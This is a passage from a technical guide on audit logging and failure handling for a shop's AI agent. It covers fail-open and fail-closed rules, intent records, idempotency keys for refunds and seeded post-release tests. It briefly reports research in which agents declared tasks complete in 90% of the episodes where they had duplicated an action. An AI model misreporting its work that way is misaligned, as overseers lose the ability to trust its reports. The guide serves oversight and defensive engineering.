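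Extending a waiver should require a new seeded test and approval from someone outside the team, since the team has an interest in keeping the feature live. Outside scrutiny can also prompt repairs. In 2026, after an outside review, OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring to all reinforcement learning training runs of its most capable models.

Waivers work better with an expiry date than with a condition for ending them. For organisations that have no process for reviewing records and do not plan to create one, the lesson *Visibility* suggests the option of leaving the Compliance API off and writing down what would cause them to turn it on. If the condition is "when we have a reviewer", it may never be met, whereas a date would at least prompt somebody to reconsider.

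**Missing owners** are common because people change jobs. The shop can link each waiver to its owner's staff account. When the account closes, the waiver lapses unless the deputy takes over within a week. Anthropic's personal API keys, introduced in August 2026, similarly stop working when the linked account leaves the organisation. The owner also needs the authority to switch the path off and the time to check the substitute control.

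**Unenforced restrictions** can look effective. If a company turns Cowork off, an employee can still sign in to a personal account on the same computer. Harmonic Security, which sells help with such problems, calls a company's settings "a suggestion, not a control" unless the company's network blocks personal accounts. A company can easily check this by trying to sign in to one.

Restrictions can also loosen without anyone at the company deciding to loosen them. Harmonic Security warns that a role set to "All capabilities" automatically gains each new feature that Anthropic adds. It also reports that Cowork's built-in browser became active by default on Enterprise plans on 10 September 2026, unless the company had already turned it off. A waiver written in August for an agent that worked only with files could, by mid-September, have covered one that browsed the web.

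The owner should therefore regularly test whether the agent can do what the waiver forbids. For ticket notes, the owner would use the agent's credentials to try to delete a test entry from the ticket history. If the deletion succeeds, the shop has lost its substitute control and should return the agent to drafting notes that day.

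## When recording fails after release

The verdicts for the shop's agent, including the waiver for ticket notes, depend on its telemetry continuing to work as it did in the seeded tests. But a disk can fill up, a credential can expire or a log server can crash while the agent keeps serving customers. The shop therefore has to decide before release what each path does when recording stops.

### Fail open or fail closed

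When recording fails, a path either fails open, meaning it keeps acting without a record, or fails closed, meaning it stops acting until recording works again. Ordinary tracing fails open because the exporter sends a span only after the action has finished, so a failed export cannot block the action.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that authorises agents' tool calls and can be set to fail open or fail closed. It fails open by default, even for roles that must obey a policy, so a team that never changes the setting gets the riskier mode.

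As a middle course, the runtime can buffer the record on its own disk, let the action go ahead, and send the record to the main log store later. When Shaw's service fails open, its client library uses a buffer like this. Before each call, the library writes a marker to disk to show that the call ran without a decision.

The effect classes suggest these rules:

| Effect class | If the log store stops working | Shop's path |
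|---|---|---|
| Text only | Fail open | Draft reply |
| Read | Fail open, unless a law requires the record | Order lookup |
| Reversible change | Use the buffer, and fail open if it stops too | Ticket note |
| Irreversible or external change | Use the buffer, and fail closed if it stops too | Refund |
| Permission change | Fail closed | Role grant |

A buffer is not enough for permission changes because a wrong grant could let someone erase the buffered record before it reaches the log store. The shop's managers now grant roles again, so the last rule applies only if the agent gets its role-granting tool back.

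### Recording the intent first

A path can fail closed only if its record comes before the action. As *L3M* points out, an effect and the record of its result are separate operations, so a crash can come between them. Databases handle a similar problem with write-ahead logging, which stores a description of each change before making it. For a refund, the runtime would do the following:

1. **Intent.** Write the run identifier, order number, amount and a new retry key (an idempotency key) to durable storage, and wait until the data is on disk.
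2. **Action.** Send the refund request with the retry key.
3. **Outcome.** Write the confirmation number or the refusal beside the intent.

If the first step fails, the runtime does not send the request. A crash at each later point leaves this behind:

| Point of the crash | Record | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent reaches the disk | Nothing | Not made |
| After the intent, before the request | Intent only | Not made |
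| After the request, before the reply | Intent only | Made, refused, in progress or never received |
| After the reply, before the outcome reaches the disk | Intent only | Made or refused |
| After the outcome reaches the disk | Intent and outcome | As recorded |

Three of these crashes leave the same record, so the restarted runtime can't determine from it whether the customer has the money. But it does have a list of the refunds to investigate. In Xu's tests, removing the reservation and completion records left all 170 effects with no final entry in the runtime's ledger, compared with none for the full version. The test removed several functions together, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of recording the intent.

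A database can lose records in a crash if it confirms writes before they are safely stored on disk. Shaw crashed a database configured this way in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the database, yet every hash chain still passed its check. When the database waited for the disk before confirming writes, no decisions went missing in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. These tests ran on one laptop and did not include a power failure.

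An intent is also not evidence that the action took place. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 recorded decisions reached the client after it had passed its two-second limit and given up. The shop should count an intent without a recorded outcome as unknown, not as a refund.

The extra writing slows the agent down, but not enough to matter here. Xu's full runtime handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the version that failed open. On the slower of two machines, it handled only three per second, but the shop's agent averages one every 50 seconds.

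### Resolving an intent without an outcome

If a refund's status is unknown, the runtime can look it up in the payment service, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the refund failed. *RetryBench* (2026) notes that a timed-out call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without yet being visible to a lookup. If the runtime finds nothing and sends a new request, both refunds may go through.

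Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often models repeat actions in simulated services. When the reply had been lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of cases. Waiting longer before checking helped, but with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of cases.

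A retry key makes it safe to repeat a request without knowing what happened to the first attempt. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company saves the first result for each key and returns it whenever the key reappears. Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different parameters, such as a new amount.

The first attempt has to include the key. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did.

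The runtime should generate the key and store it with the intent so that the key survives a restart. Models are unreliable at labeling their own operations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, asked a model to do this in 17 replayed episodes. When the model rewrote failed code, it gave the same operation a new identifier, and the labels did not detectably reduce harm.

Calculating the key from the request's content can instead block legitimate repeat requests. A customer who returns two $60 kettles from one order is owed two refunds, but a key based on the order number and amount would block the second. Trofimov and Novikov found 30 episodes in which such keys would have matched changes that the task required.

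Keys also prevent only repeated actions. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries after partly completed code did harm, and about a third of the harmful recoveries in their sample deleted data or made a wrong new change instead of repeating an earlier one. The runtime should therefore resolve any refund whose outcome is unknown before it lets the model plan further actions for that customer.

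Some services do not accept keys. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries repeated the action in all 400 trials of workflows that had neither a key nor a protective database rule. In another workflow, a database rule against duplicate entries blocked the second attempt. The shop could protect ticket notes this way if its ticket system accepts each note identifier only once. If a service has no such protection, a person should decide whether to repeat an irreversible action.

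### The refund that timed out

Suppose the $60 kettle refund times out and the shop's payment service follows the rules in Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. The runtime marks the refund "outcome unknown", and the agent tells the customer that it is still being processed. The repair program then takes these steps until one of them gives an answer:

1. It repeats the request with the same key and amount, leaving a longer pause after each attempt. If the first request succeeded, the service returns the saved result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the service makes the refund now.
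2. If the reply is a 500 error, it stops repeating the request and looks for the refund in the payment service's records. Stripe warns that the operation may have taken effect despite the error, and retries with that key will return the same saved error. The run identifier, stored with the refund, helps to find it.
3. After 24 hours, it stops retrying. Stripe may have deleted the key by then, so the same request could create a second refund.
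4. Staff check the ledger. If they still cannot tell what happened, they contact the payment service before paying again.

The program writes the answer beside the intent and adds it to the trace. The refund path needed this repair, which would handle the 45 refunds that time out each month.

The time limit differs between services. Stripe's newer API has a 30-day limit, while *Idempotent requests* gives a limit of 30 minutes for Chargebee, a billing service. If the shop's agent crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday, a key with a 24-hour limit is no longer safe to reuse. The program should compare each intent's age with the limit before it sends anything.

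The shop also has to check for retries inside its software libraries. In Li's tests, automatic retries that the model could not see reduced the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once, from 72% to 50%. The shop would rarely learn of the problem from the agent's own report, because agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action.

### Existing rules for failed logging

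The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), covers failed logging in control AU-5. The control requires an organisation to alert named staff within a set time, then take whatever further actions it has specified. These can include shutting the system down, but the organisation may also do nothing beyond the alert.

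Five optional enhancements go further:

| Enhancement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| AU-5(1) | A warning before log storage fills up |
| AU-5(2) | Real-time alerts for specified failures |
| AU-5(3) | Rejection or delay of traffic that would exceed log storage |
| AU-5(4) | Full shutdown, partial shutdown or a limited mode, unless another way of logging exists |
| AU-5(5) | Another way of logging |

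The shop's rules for its effect classes are close to AU-5(4). Switching off refunds while lookups continue is a partial shutdown, and a local buffer is another way of logging.

These enhancements are rarely required. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current catalogue, version 5.2.0, which NIST last modified in May 2026. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies, includes the basic control in all three baselines listed there. Only the most demanding baseline adds the first two enhancements, and none includes AU-5(3), (4) or (5). A cloud provider can therefore meet these baselines without shutting down when logging fails.

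NIST has not yet adapted the catalogue to agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, still lists the single-agent and multi-agent versions as proposed.

Microsoft's *Audit* describes a Windows setting that fails closed by halting the computer with the error "Audit Failed" if Windows cannot write to the security log. An administrator then has to sign in, clear the log and reset the option. The setting is off by default, and Microsoft warns that the abrupt halt can irreparably damage applications or data. An agent's runtime can stop more safely by refusing new refunds and finishing the ones already in progress.

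Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other software, is a less drastic example. According to HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices*, when one of Vault's audit logs blocks, requests do not complete until staff restore the log.

### What failing closed costs

A log store that works 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of a 30-day month:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43 minutes.

If actions are spread evenly and every path fails closed without a buffer, the monthly effect on the shop is:

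| Path | Actions a month | Actions affected | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Order lookup | 40,000 | 40 | The customer gets no answer |
| Ticket note | 8,000 | 8 | The note arrives late |
| Refund | 3,000 | 3 | The refund arrives late |
| Role grant | 20 | 0.02 | One grant in about four years arrives late |

Failing closed is a poor choice for lookups. It would leave 40 customers without an answer to avoid losing 40 traces, about 36 of which the shop would have discarded anyway through sampling. For refunds, it would cause three short delays, and a working buffer would prevent even those. For role grants, it would cause almost no disruption because they are so rare.

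Real outages can coincide with heavy traffic. If all 43 minutes fell when traffic was three times the usual level, failing closed would affect 9 refunds and 120 lookups. The agent's own downtime also adds to the total downtime. If the agent and the log store each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a path that needs both is down for about 86 minutes a month.

Failing closed doesn't help when recording breaks after the action. When Xu made evidence writes fail at that point, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the runtime does not mark actions complete without evidence. The shop would have to check the payment ledger to resolve such refunds.

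### When someone causes the outage

Failing closed gives an attacker a new way to stop the service. Microsoft warns that an attacker could force a Windows machine to shut down by generating enough security events. Ordinary faults can also stop a service. Vault, for example, can stop because of a full disk or a single entry too long for the system log.

This is a strong argument against making the whole agent fail closed, but the shop can limit the damage in three ways.

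Buffers let refunds continue during most outages. Xu's runtime used about 10 kilobytes of extra storage per action, so a day of the shop's actions would need only about 17 megabytes. An attacker could still try to fill the buffer with lookups, so refunds need reserved space. A second log store also helps. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that Vault accepts a request if at least one of its logs can record it. The team has to set up the second log in advance, because a blocked Vault cannot process the request to add one.

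**Limits by class** keep the rest of the agent running, so customers can still ask where their orders are if both the log store and the buffer fail.

**A manual route** lets staff issue refunds directly through the payment service. The three refunds in a 43-minute outage would take them about six minutes, but the 100 refunds in a full day would take more than three hours. Staff should first check the list of unknown refunds, or they may pay someone twice.

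An attacker who defeats both the log store and the buffer can still delay refunds. For the shop, that is better than failing open, which would let the same attacker switch off recording and then request as many refunds as possible. But if a hospital agent orders urgent medicine, a delay could injure someone, so the hospital would need a second log store and a staffed manual route before it could safely let those orders fail closed.

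### Changes that call for a new test

Recording can also stop working because somebody changes the system. The shop should repeat its seeded tests after any of these changes:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The model words or combines its requests differently | Every path, using the live model |
| New or altered tool | The tool bypasses the shared recording function | That tool and every path that can reach it |
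| Changed credential | The software can no longer write to the log, or the agent gains access | Every path that uses the credential |
| New sampling rule | The rule discards runs that the shop meant to keep | Every path whose traces the shop keeps in full |

Model updates need a broad test because models handle faults differently. Li found duplicate rates ranging from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to 83% for the much older GPT-4.1 when a reply was lost, a server error was misleading or a batch was only partly complete. The test should run automatically when a new value appears in the trace field that records which model answered.

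Even a tool's description can affect the number of duplicates. When Li left the tools unchanged but removed statements in their descriptions about how long new data took to appear in lookups, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% of matched episodes.

HashiCorp's *Performance Replication Error Failed to enable replicated audit backend permission denied* describes a case in which Vault copied a new audit log's configuration to a second group of servers that did not have permission to write to the log. Those servers could not complete any requests until an administrator granted the permission. dc-tec's *Audit request and response failures*, a guide for the related product OpenBao, also warns that a log path can work on one server and fail on another. The shop should therefore send seeded actions through every server that runs the agent.

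### Seeded actions after release

Silent loss is harder to handle than an outage because the log store accepts each record and then loses it. The runtime receives no error, so the fail-closed rule never triggers. Shaw's seven missing decisions were lost this way.

The shop can detect silent loss by continuing to seed actions after release. For example, a program could make one test refund an hour and check that a complete record arrives. If a fault loses records at random, the formula from the pre-release tests gives the time needed for a 95% chance of noticing:

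| Share of records lost | Time for a 95% chance of detection |
|---:|---:|
| All | 1 hour |
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 10% | 29 hours |
| 1% | 12 days |

Seeded actions therefore find large losses quickly and small ones slowly. The daily comparison with the payment ledger is better at finding a few missing refunds. Seeding is most valuable on rarely used paths. With 20 role grants a month, a day with no grants in the log is normal, so nobody would notice that recording had stopped.

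Sampling complicates the check for lookups because the shop deliberately discards 90% of their traces. The shop could mark seeded lookups to be kept, but they would then bypass the sampling rule, which the test should cover. Instead, it can seed one lookup an hour and raise an alert if none of the last 48 has a trace. If 10% sampling is working properly, the chance that all 48 traces are discarded is 0.6%.

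The checking program should run on a different machine from the log store and send a regular signal that it is working. If the signal stops, a separate service should alert someone.

After an outage, staff should send a seeded refund and confirm that its record reaches the log store before they switch the refund path back on. They should then deliver the buffered records, resolve every intent that has no recorded outcome, and check the records for the whole period against the payment ledger.
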